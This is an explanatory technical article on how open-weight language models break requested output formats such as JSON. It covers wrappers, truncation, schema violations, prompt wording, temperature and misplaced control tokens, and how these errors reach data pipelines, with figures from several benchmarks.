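# Format Errors in the Output of Open Language Models and Their Effect on Data Pipelines

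## What happens between a format instruction and a stored label?

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that takes in raw material, such as customer reviews or scanned invoices, and writes out records that other programs can use. Many pipelines now include a large language model, which sorts texts into categories, extracts names and dates, or writes new examples for training another model. Format errors arise when the model's text has to be converted into the record with fixed fields that the next program requires.

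*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who use a model to score documents for a vague property such as educational quality, train a small classifier on the scores, and use the classifier to filter an enormous corpus. An error in the scores passes into the classifier and then affects which documents it selects. The survey also notes that most evaluations of generated data measure only whether the data improved a later model, and few inspect the data directly.

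A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that the software represents as numbers. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues any sequence of tokens in a plausible way. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, and developers often add training on preferences between rival responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model usually follows instructions. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on any serving software, the program that loads the model, passes requests to it and returns its text. Structured output is a reply that must match a form a program can read, such as a JSON record, tagged text or a single label from a list.

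Instruction tuning makes a model likely to follow a requested format but doesn't guarantee it, and a format instruction can also change the content of the reply. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with instructions to avoid commas, the word "the", or bullet points. A judge model rated the answers less comprehensive in all eight categories of an 80-question benchmark, except for Llama's short mathematics answers. None of these instructions involved JSON, but the results are a reason to check a reply's content even when its format is correct.

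### One review through the pipeline

For example, a shop might want to count the complaints among its customer reviews. One review reads, "The blender came with a cracked jug and nobody answers my emails." The shop's prompt contains this review, along with instructions to decide whether it is a complaint and to reply only in JSON, a notation that writes a record as named fields inside braces. It also contains a schema, which formally specifies the fields a record must have and the values each may take. This schema requires a "label" field, which must be "complaint" or "not a complaint", and a "reason" field of at most 200 characters.

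The serving software first runs the prompt through a chat template, a script that converts a list of messages into the exact token format used to train the model. The template inserts control tokens, which are reserved for marking boundaries such as the start of a turn, the end of reasoning or the start of a tool call (a request to run another program). Control tokens differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a software library that runs many open-weight models, compares two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One needs tokens around each user message, while the other needs a token naming the speaker. Using the wrong set makes performance drastically worse. Many templates also end with tokens that open the model's own turn. Without them, the model may continue writing the customer's review instead of classifying it.

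The model then generates the reply one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software either takes the most probable one (greedy decoding, or "temperature zero") or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Generation stops when the model produces the control token for the end of a reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit. Opening braces and the word "complaint" are selected in the same way as any other tokens, so nothing enforces the schema unless the operator has switched on constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate it.

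Next, the software converts the token numbers back into text. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the text still includes the control tokens and the entire prompt, so the calling program has to extract the reply.

The parser is the code that turns this text into fields, a label or a tool call. A strict JSON parser accepts the reply only if all of it is valid JSON. The validator then checks the parsed record against the schema. If the record passes, the pipeline writes "complaint" into the row for this review. If the parser finds no record, the pipeline applies a fallback rule, such as discarding the review, assigning a default label or asking the model again.

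Validators differ in strictness, which matters when comparing failure rates. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic using the default mode of Pydantic, a Python library for checking records. This mode ignores extra fields and converts some values of the wrong type, so the text "42" passes where the schema requires the number 42. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) counts the same reply as a type mismatch.

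### Six replies to the same review

Here are six things a model might return for the blender review.

~~~
Correct
{"label": "complaint", "reason": "The jug was cracked and support does not reply."}

Fenced
```json
{"label": "complaint", "reason": "The jug was cracked and support does not reply."}
```

Prose first
Here is the classification you asked for:
{"label": "complaint", "reason": "The jug was cracked and support does not reply."}

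Truncated
{"label": "complaint", "reason": "The jug was cracked and supp

Unlisted label
{"label": "product defect", "reason": "The jug was cracked and support does not reply."}

Wrong label
{"label": "not a complaint", "reason": "The customer describes a delivery."}
~~~

The triple backticks in the fenced reply are a code fence, which chat interfaces use to display code neatly but a strict parser rejects. A person would record the same label for all of the first four replies, while a strict pipeline records it for only one.

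| Reply | Strict parser | Validator | Layer of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts | accepts | none |
| Fenced | rejects at the first backtick | does not run | wrapper |
| Prose first | rejects at the first word | does not run | wrapper |
| Truncated | rejects where the text ends | does not run | parse failure |
| Unlisted label | accepts | rejects | schema violation |
| Wrong label | accepts | accepts | value error |

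### Which component can detect which error

Wrappers and misplaced control tokens form the outermost layer of errors, and the record inside them may be perfect. The parser reports only that the text is not JSON. Finding the cause requires the raw reply, and for control tokens it can require the raw token sequence, because the conversion to text may have deleted them. A wrapper can also hide another error. When Verma stripped the code fence from 681 rejected replies and validated what was left, just under half passed. The rest also broke the schema, mostly by exceeding a length cap, although the original error message had mentioned only invalid JSON. In the shop's pipeline, a fenced record with a 900-character reason would produce the same message as a fenced record with nothing else wrong.

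A parse failure is a reply from which the parser cannot extract a record or label. Wrappers cause many of these failures under a strict parser, but removing them does not repair damaged JSON. *templar* (2026), which describes a system for drafting radiology report templates, examined 409 raw outputs from locally run models. Its software removed code fences and reasoning blocks before parsing, but the parser still rejected 115 outputs (28.1%). Truncation caused most of these failures. The parser's error messages did not reliably identify the cause. When a model abandoned a record in the middle of a string and began a new one, the parser reported an "invalid control character", which here means a stray character such as a line break, not a control token.

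Serving software often gives better evidence of truncation than a parser error, because it returns a finish reason with each reply. *templar* also tried five models from ByteDance's Doubao Seed series on one real prompt. Four returned JSON that was cut off after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens, each with the finish reason "length", even though the request had set no limit. If a pipeline discards the finish reason, its developer has to guess the cause from the parser's error message.

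Truncation also makes the order of fields matter. The label in the truncated blender reply is readable because "label" comes first. If the schema had put "reason" first, the reply would have been cut off before the label, and no repair program could have recovered it.

In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting complex records from documents, 41 replies failed to parse because they were empty, making up 40% of all recorded failures. Nearly half of the empty replies came from companies' annual and quarterly filings. Trailing commas (a comma after the last item, which JSON forbids) and truncated replies together made up nearly a third of the failures.

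How much this layer matters depends heavily on the model. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models the same 5,000 text records, with the schema in the prompt and greedy decoding. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, returned unparsable JSON on 659 records, while six models had no parse failures at all. (The company behind the benchmark entered a product of its own, though neither of these figures depends on its ranking.)

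A schema violation is output that parses but breaks a rule of the schema. "Product defect" is a sensible description of a cracked jug, and the validator rejects it only because the schema lists the permitted labels. If the shop had declared "label" to be any text, the record would have passed and a third category would have appeared in the complaint count. The validator therefore catches only what the schema forbids. A faithful answer can also break the schema. In Verma's study, a GPT-5.6 model had to make an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. It returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name well but breaks the rule that identifiers begin with a letter.

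*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting records from documents, found that some models with fewer than four billion parameters returned JSON that mirrored the schema instead of filling it in. For the blender review, the "label" field would contain the list of permitted labels. Other small models returned the right structure but left most of the fields empty. A validator catches an empty field only if the schema forbids it.

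Neither program detects value errors. The blender reply with the wrong label is valid JSON with a permitted label and a reason of acceptable length. Finding the error requires comparing the label with the review, using a person, a second model or a set of trusted answers. Singh and colleagues describe a meeting transcript that gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years", for which a model returned "25 to 35". The open-weight model GLM-4.7 was the most accurate for values on their text records. About 97% of its replies passed the parsing and schema checks, but it got only 83.0% of field values exactly right. Both figures are averages that give harder schemas more weight.

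That gap somewhat overstates the trouble for a labelling task. The benchmark requires an exact match, so "United States" scores zero when the reference answer is "American". Near-synonyms aren't a problem when the model chooses between two fixed labels, but it can still choose the wrong one, and well-formed wrong labels look the same in a table as right ones.

The layers also make "accuracy" ambiguous in this field. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) counts a mathematics answer as a success only if it is correct and in valid JSON. The fenced blender reply would fail by that standard but pass if the scoring ignored the fence, so the same model could have two different accuracy scores, both valid.

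### Why a passing test proves little

The same instruction can succeed on one review and fail on the next. It can also fail when someone rewords the prompt or runs the same prompt again. This inconsistency is harder to catch than a constant fault. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts despite an instruction not to, which a single test would have revealed. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same instruction in a three-step task. It fenced 20 of 82 first attempts when identifying entities, 17 of 82 when gathering facts, and none of 82 when writing the final answer. A developer who tested only the last step would have concluded that the model never uses fences. Both models are closed, but anyone testing an open model faces the same risk.

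The wording of a request can also change the format of the reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, reworded requests for a bare label or a single choice without changing their content. In tests of five compact models on 150 queries, some rewordings produced conversational prose instead of the label, even at temperature zero. Programs that looked for an exact match then evaluated the replies incorrectly without raising an error.

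Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of instability in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a word count or a JSON reply. For each prompt they wrote nine variants: three rephrasings, three with an extra harmless requirement, and three with a slightly different requirement or task. A model earned credit for a case only if it satisfied the original prompt and all nine variants. In a separate test, they ran each original prompt ten times with sampling and again required ten successes. These are the results for four open-weight models, as percentages of cases.

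| Model | One prompt, one run | Same prompt, all ten runs | All ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Most of these requirements are simpler than a schema, so the numbers don't predict how often a JSON pipeline will fail. They do show that failures cluster. If Qwen3-8B's failures were independent, with a success rate of 87.6% on each try, it would pass all ten tries in about 27% of cases (0.876 to the tenth power). It passed all ten in 58.8% of cases on related prompts and 71.0% on repeated runs. The model succeeds nearly every time on some prompts and is less reliable on others, so a test on ten similar reviews may include only prompts it handles well.

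Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but a single test is still not sufficient. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists two other reasons why identical requests can give different replies: small differences in floating-point arithmetic and unannounced model updates by the provider. Someone running a downloaded model can rule out unannounced updates by keeping the same files, but the arithmetic can still vary.

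Even without clustering, small tests miss rare faults. Suppose 2% of replies break the format, independently of one another. A test of 20 reviews will then show no failures about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and it takes 149 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A run over 100,000 reviews would produce about 2,000 broken replies.

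## How often do open models break a requested format, and what makes it vary?

The 2% failure rate in that example was an assumption. Published rates for open-weight models range from under 0.1% of replies to more than 80%. They vary because the models differ, and also because researchers ask for the format in different ways and define failure differently.

### One task, 22 models and five ways of asking

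*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on turning office emails into JSON records. The models came from five families (Qwen3, Phi, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3) and had from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 995 emails fall into five groups of 199: IT support tickets, sick leave, project extensions, conference registrations and equipment loans. The records are small. A support ticket has five fields, and a loan request adds a list of items, each with a type and a quantity.

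OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o wrote the test cases, filling in a record first and then composing an email around it. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and removed or corrected those that didn't match. Every email therefore contains everything the record needs. Real emails often leave something out, so the models would probably do worse on them than these results suggest.

The five set-ups differ in the prompt and in the format enforcement. The prompt either contains the schema and an example record or doesn't mention the structure. The request tells Ollama, the serving software, to enforce nothing, valid JSON of any shape, or the schema itself. Each row below covers 21,890 replies, one from each model to each email.

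| Set-up | Failed replies | Fully correct replies | Mistakes | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic JSON enforcement, no schema in prompt | 726 | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 |
| Schema in prompt only | 1,597 | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 |
| Schema in prompt, generic JSON enforcement | 445 | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 |
| Schema enforcement, no schema in prompt | 135 | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 |
| Schema in prompt, schema enforcement | 18 | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 |

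A reply counts as failed if it is empty, can't be parsed or breaks the schema fatally. The parser searches for a JSON record inside any surrounding text, so an opening sentence doesn't by itself make a reply fail. Wrong values and extra keys count as mistakes, while missing keys and missing values count as omissions. One reply can contain several of either.

When the schema was in the prompt but not enforced, 7.3% of replies failed. Also enforcing it cut failures to 0.08%, but the number of fully correct replies fell very slightly and the number of mistakes rose by 46%. Part of the increase comes from how mistakes are counted. A failed reply has no fields to mark wrong, so its bad values are counted only when enforcement turns it into a record.

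Bookkeeping can't explain all of the difference. With the schema only in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model failed on just one email and got 433 records fully right, but with enforcement it got 364. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved with enforcement, from at most 205 fully correct records to 390. A later section covers the larger dispute over whether forcing a format makes the answers themselves worse.

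The 7.3% is also a poor guide to any particular model. Tenckhoff and colleagues trace the high count mainly to Microsoft's Phi3 family, which performed very badly with the prompt-only set-up. The researchers gave each model 10 points for a fully correct reply and took off 1 for a mistake, 2 for an omission and 15 for a failure. Putting the schema in the prompt alone scored best for 11 models, and adding schema enforcement scored best for eight. But applying the same points to the totals in the table gives 53,200 with enforcement and 34,026 without it, because a few models fail so often without enforcement. Users therefore have a reason to leave enforcement off only if they have tested their model and found that it performs well without it.

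Adding generic JSON enforcement to a prompt that already contained the schema removed most of the failures, but omissions rose from 2,879 to 13,506. The replies were valid JSON with parts of the record missing. No experiment in the study isolates the reason.

### Two scores, and what model size predicts

Tenckhoff and colleagues score each model at two levels. The field-level score is an F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model returned belongs in the record) with recall (how much of the record the model returned). They calculate it separately for keys and values, and give values three times the weight:

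F1 = 0.25 × F1 for keys + 0.75 × F1 for values

Values can receive partial credit. A text value receives full credit if it is only a few characters away from the reference, and less than half credit if it differs more. Writing the number 42 as the text "42" receives 0.2.

The document-level score gives no credit for near misses:

Document score = (fully correct replies ÷ all replies) × (1 − failed replies ÷ all replies)

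For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with the schema in the prompt only, this is 433/995 × (1 − 1/995), or about 0.43.

A model can have a high F1 and a very low document score. In the prompt-only set-up, F1 ranges only from 0.89 to 0.96 across the 22 models, while the document score ranges from 0.01 to 0.52. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3 has an F1 of 0.95 and a document score of 0.01, so a developer who chose it on F1 alone would get almost no usable records.

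Size predicts the document score poorly. Qwen3 scores 0.40 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.39 with 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.39 with 7 billion and 0.33 with 32 billion. Phi4-mini, which is the same size as the small Phi3, scores 0.38. Very small models tend to score low (Gemma 3 with one billion parameters scores 0.10), but Gemma 3 with 12 billion scores 0.49, higher than two of the three 70-billion-parameter models. Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that the prompting set-up matters more than size. The document scores are consistent with that, but the model families also differ in age and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

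Model size changes the kind of error. In the prompt-only set-up, 36.8% of faulty records from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lacked a required key, compared with 1.2% of those from the 7-billion-parameter version. At 7 billion parameters and above, more than 90% of faulty records contained a wrong value.

The best open model, Gemma 3 27B, got only about half the records fully right, the same as GPT-4o. Some of the failures are due to exact matching, because the support-ticket schema asks for a free-text description of the problem, which can be correct without matching the reference word for word.

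### Newer models

The models in that benchmark date from 2024 and 2025. Singh and colleagues included several newer models in the Structured Output Benchmark. Besides the 5,000 text records, they used 209 document pages and 115 meeting transcripts, all supplied as text so that the results wouldn't depend on how well a model processes images or audio. They limited replies to 2,048 tokens and switched off reasoning where the provider allowed it. These are the results for six open-weight models, in percent.

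| Model | Text: valid record | Text: values exactly right | Text: whole record right | Pages: valid record | Transcripts: valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.4 | 82.8 | 51.9 | 85.4 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 79.8 | 47.7 | 99.5 | 77.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 99.1 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 90.4 | 99.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 90.9 | 72.4 | 38.2 | 82.4 | 90.4 |
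| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 37.6 | 74.6 | 53.9 |

A record is valid here if it parses and fits the schema. On text, most of the 21 models score near the maximum on this and the other structural measures, but the share of values exactly right ranges from 69.3% to 83.0%. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B is the most reliable of the six on format but fourth on values. The closed model GPT-5.4 returned a valid record almost every time, yet GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-35B matched or slightly beat it on values. A developer choosing between recent open models for text like this could use format scores to rule some out, but would learn little else from them.

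GPT-OSS-20B scores much lower than the other models on values, and a good part of the gap comes from its format failures. Singh and colleagues give a reply no credit for its values if it doesn't parse or fit the schema. Dividing the model's value score by its valid-record rate suggests that about 81% of values were right when the record was valid, against about 85% for GLM-4.7. Better formatting would therefore recover many correct answers from this model. The 2,048-token limit may have caused some of the parse failures, but the published breakdown of errors doesn't count truncated replies separately.

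### When the answer is a single number

Many pipelines ask for much less than a record. Commonly, a model used as a judge reads an answer and returns only a score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompted seven judges to return one integer from 1 to 10 and nothing else. The study is about bias in the scores, but it also analyzes the replies from which the parser couldn't extract a score. The first five judges in this table are open-weight. The last four columns divide each judge's failures by type, in percent.

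| Judge | Replies with no usable score (%) | Score in words | Outside 1–10 | Range or approximation | Truncated before score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 31 | 24 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1 | 28 | 21 | 11 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8 | 22 | 19 | 12 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6 | 30 | 22 | 14 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4 | 27 | 25 | 16 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 18 |
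| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 42 | 26 | 21 | 11 |

A score in words is a reply such as "well done", a range is a reply such as "7–8", and an out-of-range score is a number such as 0 or 11. Some replies were truncated because the software stopped every reply after 16 tokens, which is enough for a number but too few if the model starts with an explanation.

The division of failures into types is approximate. For Qwen3-14B, 47% of a 1.8% failure rate is about 0.8% of all replies, but Xu and colleagues report that only 0.4% reached the token limit. Gemma-3-12B has a smaller mismatch. The overall failure rates don't depend on this division. Between 1% and 3% of replies were unusable, even with a one-number format, greedy decoding and a very blunt instruction.

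### The wording of the prompt

The clearest evidence about causes concerns the wording of the prompt, because researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open-weight models, most with seven or eight billion parameters, to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. The reply had to be a JSON record with the category, a short quotation supporting it and three key phrases. They wrote one base prompt and three rewordings with the same labels, fields and limits, then ran each version three times at a temperature of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of replies from which they could extract a valid JSON object, ignoring any text around it.

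| Model | Base prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 97.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 84.7 |
| Falcon3-7B | 96.8 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| LFM2-8B | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

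Each cell is based on 12,000 replies, so the large drops can't be due to chance. No wording is bad for every model. Rewording 2 works very badly for Llama but is by far the best for Olmo, while rewording 3 works well for Llama and very badly for Qwen. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore fail on its replacement.

The choice of category was much steadier. When Maiti and Chowdhury looked for a category anywhere in the reply, even in broken JSON, Llama and Qwen often gave the same one under the base prompt and a rewording more than 90% of the time. The models still knew what the article was about, and what changed was the packaging. (Olmo was less consistent on both.)

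Some of the collapse may be truncation, because replies stopped at 150 tokens and a wording that encouraged a long quotation or a chatty introduction could have pushed the end of the record past that limit. On the stricter count of replies that contained only JSON, six models from six developers all scored between 12.9% and 15.2% with the base prompt. Such different models would be unlikely to agree so closely without a common cause, which suggests that something in the shared set-up put extra text around the JSON. The comparison between wordings is more trustworthy than these absolute rates.

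Liu and Meng compared four types of task across five models. They found that rewording a request could make a model reply conversationally instead of giving only a label, and that the structure of the task predicted these failures better than the identity of the model. In the table above, the choice of model makes a very large difference, but Maiti and Chowdhury used only one task, so they couldn't have seen an effect of task type. The two results are consistent if the failure depends on the combination of model, task and wording, in which case a test of any one of these alone won't predict it.

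Newer models are sensitive to wording too. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested up to thirteen models, including the open-weight Qwen 3.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of their tests required an exact number of words. Across eleven models, 49.5% of replies complied with "Answer using exactly N words", compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

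The length of an instruction and the position of the number in it affect compliance, as well as negation. Zhan and colleagues tested positive instructions that were longer or mentioned the number later in the sentence. In the nine models they could compare, compliance was 54.9% for the original, 48.2% for the longer version and 36.7% when the number came late, which was only slightly above the 33.8% for the "avoid" version. Wording also had an effect in a separate test that required strict JSON, but in a different direction, so advice based on word-count instructions doesn't transfer to JSON.

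Wording can also change which model appears best. When Zhan and colleagues switched to "Use no word count except N", the order reversed for 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order under both wordings. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third, and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Dong and colleagues found that models sometimes satisfied a prompt in some of ten runs but not in others. The runs used random sampling, which is an obvious cause of this variation. The effect of the temperature setting is less well established.

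Temperature changes the odds between competing tokens by raising them to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. Suppose a model starts a reply with an opening brace with a probability of 90% and with the word "Here" with a probability of 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and the reply starts with "Here" about 1.2% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the odds become 3 to 1, and the reply starts with "Here" 25% of the time. At temperature zero, the software always picks the brace.

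By the same arithmetic, a low temperature doesn't always prevent format errors. It makes the model's most likely output more frequent, whether or not that output follows the instruction. If "Here" has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding picks it every time, while sampling sometimes produces the brace.

Direct measurements on structured output are scarce. In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) trained two small open-weight models to reason in six labelled parts taken from a school of Indian logic. Each model kept strictly to the format on 4 of 10 test problems, and the larger one gave the right answer on all 10. Sathish reports that temperature and the formatting instructions strongly affected performance, and that the best settings differed between the two models. With only ten problems, a 40% result is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The study is too small to recommend a particular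 temperature, but it does give a reason to test several on one's own task. High temperatures can also disrupt control tokens in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the next section covers.

### Long replies and long lists of rules

A longer reply gives a model more chances to break the format. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of breaking it, a 100-token reply would fail about 1% of the time and a 10,000-token reply about 63% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this calculation only shows how a tiny error rate per token could lead to a high failure rate in long replies.

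Researchers have mostly measured truncation, as in the Doubao replies described earlier, rather than whether models depart from the format as they write. None of the experiments in this section varies the length of the output while keeping the task and schema the same, so the idea that models depart from the format in long replies remains a conjecture here. The poor results of GPT-OSS-20B on meeting transcripts don't test this idea either, because the model wrote short replies to long inputs.

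There is better evidence on how the number of requirements affects compliance. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. Most rules required or banned a particular word, and a program checked them all. By 80 rules, practically no essays from any of the models satisfied every rule. This held for all four ways of laying out the rules, and whether the rules were in the system prompt (the standing instructions) or the user's message.

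This is roughly what one would expect even from a model that usually follows each rule. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. A schema with dozens of fields also imposes dozens of rules, though copying a field name is presumably easier than avoiding a common word for a whole essay. The experiment supports keeping schemas short, but its numbers don't apply to JSON.

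### The kind of input

Singh and colleagues found that a model's format reliability can vary widely with the material. GPT-OSS-20B returned valid records for 85.8% of the text tasks, 74.6% of the document pages and 53.9% of the transcripts. Gemma-4-31B also made its most format errors on transcripts, but it was nearly perfect on document pages. Transcripts are not harder for every model to format, since Nemotron-3-Nano-30B did exactly as well on them as on text.

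The transcripts differ from the text records in more than subject matter. They are longer, and 98% of their schemas are in the hardest category, compared with 61% for the text records. The experiment therefore shows that a format score from one kind of document may not hold for another, but not whether the subject matter, the length of the input or the schema is responsible. There are also only 115 transcripts, so a difference of a few points means little.

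Moving from text to transcripts affects the accuracy of values more consistently than it affects format, with every model getting far fewer values right. The best score for exact values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on document pages and 23.7% on transcripts. A pipeline that moves from short articles to meeting transcripts may keep producing valid records at about the same rate while most of the values in them are wrong.

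### Rare formats

Most of these studies use JSON, which is probably one of the easiest formats. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 44 tasks in 18 formats, from JSON and CSV tables to web pages and diagrams. Six of the models were open-weight, with up to eight billion parameters. All 12 date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores describe an older generation. For text formats, 20% of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on whether it contains the expected fields, so a low score can mean broken syntax, missing content or both.

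According to Jiang and colleagues, most models scored above 90% when writing common formats such as JSON, CSV and YAML (a notation that marks structure with indentation), but the open models averaged 8.58% on TOML, a less common notation for configuration files. The exact TOML figure is a little uncertain because the paper's discussion of the result refers to a temperature of 1, while its list of settings gives 0.

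The open models also did worse on common formats than "most models above 90%" suggests. Their scores for writing the five text formats average about 55, or about 67 without TOML if the formats count equally. Much of the claim must therefore rest on the closed models' scores.

Most models scored above 90% when converting TOML to JSON, but they had trouble producing TOML. This is probably because they saw much less TOML than JSON in training. Jiang and colleagues also note that models do worse on less frequent formats, but they didn't measure how often each format appears in the training data, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. Mermaid and TikZ, two notations for drawing diagrams, were also hard, but they require a model to plan a picture too, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the formats being rare.

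One of the failures was in the markers around the output, not in the requested format. The prompt told models to put their output between an opening and a closing marker. When converting TOML to YAML, Phi-3-mini often added a stray vertical bar before the closing marker, which hurt its results badly. A model can get any marker that a pipeline invents wrong, because the marker is itself a small, rare format.

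Familiarity can't fully explain the variation, however. Lists with dashes are very common in online text, and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) includes a simple request to arrange the body of a text in them. Llama 3 models complied almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99, while Qwen3 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.07. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did respectably on the JSON emails, so a model's record on one common format is a poor guide to its record on another.

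Turning on a model's reasoning mode can also change which rules it breaks. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared modes in the open-weight Qwen3 and Hunyuan models and found that reasoning can worsen compliance with particular constraints without the change showing in average accuracy. A developer who turns on reasoning to improve the labels should retest the format.

Even among familiar formats, the choice can affect a model's measured score. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues asked 13 open-weight models to extract names and other details from text and return them as JSON, XML (which puts each value between named tags) or simple key-value pairs. Across seven benchmarks, the choice of format changed F1 by 2 to 46 points. A change as large as 46 points can change which of two models scores higher, so an extraction score is hard to interpret without knowing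 the format used.

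## How do control tokens end up in the wrong place?

The failure rates so far count every unusable reply as the model's failure. Some of those replies may have been correct when the model generated them, because several programs handle the text on its way in and out. The blender review passed through a chat template, the model, a conversion back into text and a parser. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a documentation page on model training, also lists the step between the template and the model, in which a tokenizer converts the prompt into numbers called token IDs. Any of these stages can lose, add or misread a control token. The calling program gets only the final result, so a server fault can look the same as a model's failure to follow instructions.

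Most of the detailed evidence comes from agents, programs that let a model call tools over many turns. Tool calls depend heavily on control tokens. A pipeline that asks for one JSON record per review uses the same templates and servers, but these faults have fewer chances to occur in it.

### How gpt-oss marks the parts of a reply

OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b use a format called Harmony, and OpenAI warns that they won't work correctly without it. Each reply is a single stream of tokens divided into channels. The "analysis" channel holds the model's reasoning, "commentary" holds tool calls and plans for using tools, and "final" holds the answer for the user. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) lists seven control tokens that mark the boundaries in this stream.

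| Control token | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Start | A new message, followed by the role of its author |
| Channel | The name of the channel comes next |
| Constrain | The type of the content comes next, such as JSON |
| Message | The body of the message begins |
| End | The message is over, but the reply continues |
| Return | The reply is over and contains a final answer |
| Call | The reply is over and contains a tool call |

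Suppose the shop's model could look up an order before classifying a review. A well-formed reply would look like this, with the control tokens written as words in capitals:

~~~
CHANNEL analysis MESSAGE I should check the order first. END
START assistant CHANNEL commentary to=functions.find_order
  CONSTRAIN json MESSAGE {"order": 4471} CALL
~~~

The server has to separate this stream into the reasoning, the name of the tool ("find_order") and the tool's arguments. It can do that reliably only if every boundary is in the right place.

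### A channel token inside a tool's name

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. They ran the model on vLLM, a widely used open-source server. Some of the tool calls had no arguments, and others had names containing the text of a control token.

In one task, the model set out to read lines 340 to 380 of a file in SymPy, a mathematics library, using a tool called "file_read". The relevant part of the stream should have followed the first pattern below, but it followed the second. ("Code" is a content type, like "json" in the example above.)

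~~~
Expected: to=functions.file_read code MESSAGE {...} CALL
Observed: to=functions.file_read CHANNEL commentary code MESSAGE {...} CALL
~~~

The extra channel token was the only defect, and the file path and line numbers were intact. But the parser read the tool's name as "file_read" followed by the text of the channel token and "commentary". No such tool existed, so the agent program rejected the call with an invalid tool name error.

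The model then reasoned, "Actually the tool name is file_read. Use that," although it had already used that name. The name in its second call had no stray token, but the call was on the analysis channel, where tool calls don't belong, and the server never ran it. On the third turn, the model stopped trying to read those lines and searched the project for a phrase instead. The stray token therefore wasted two turns and left the agent without information it had been trying to get.

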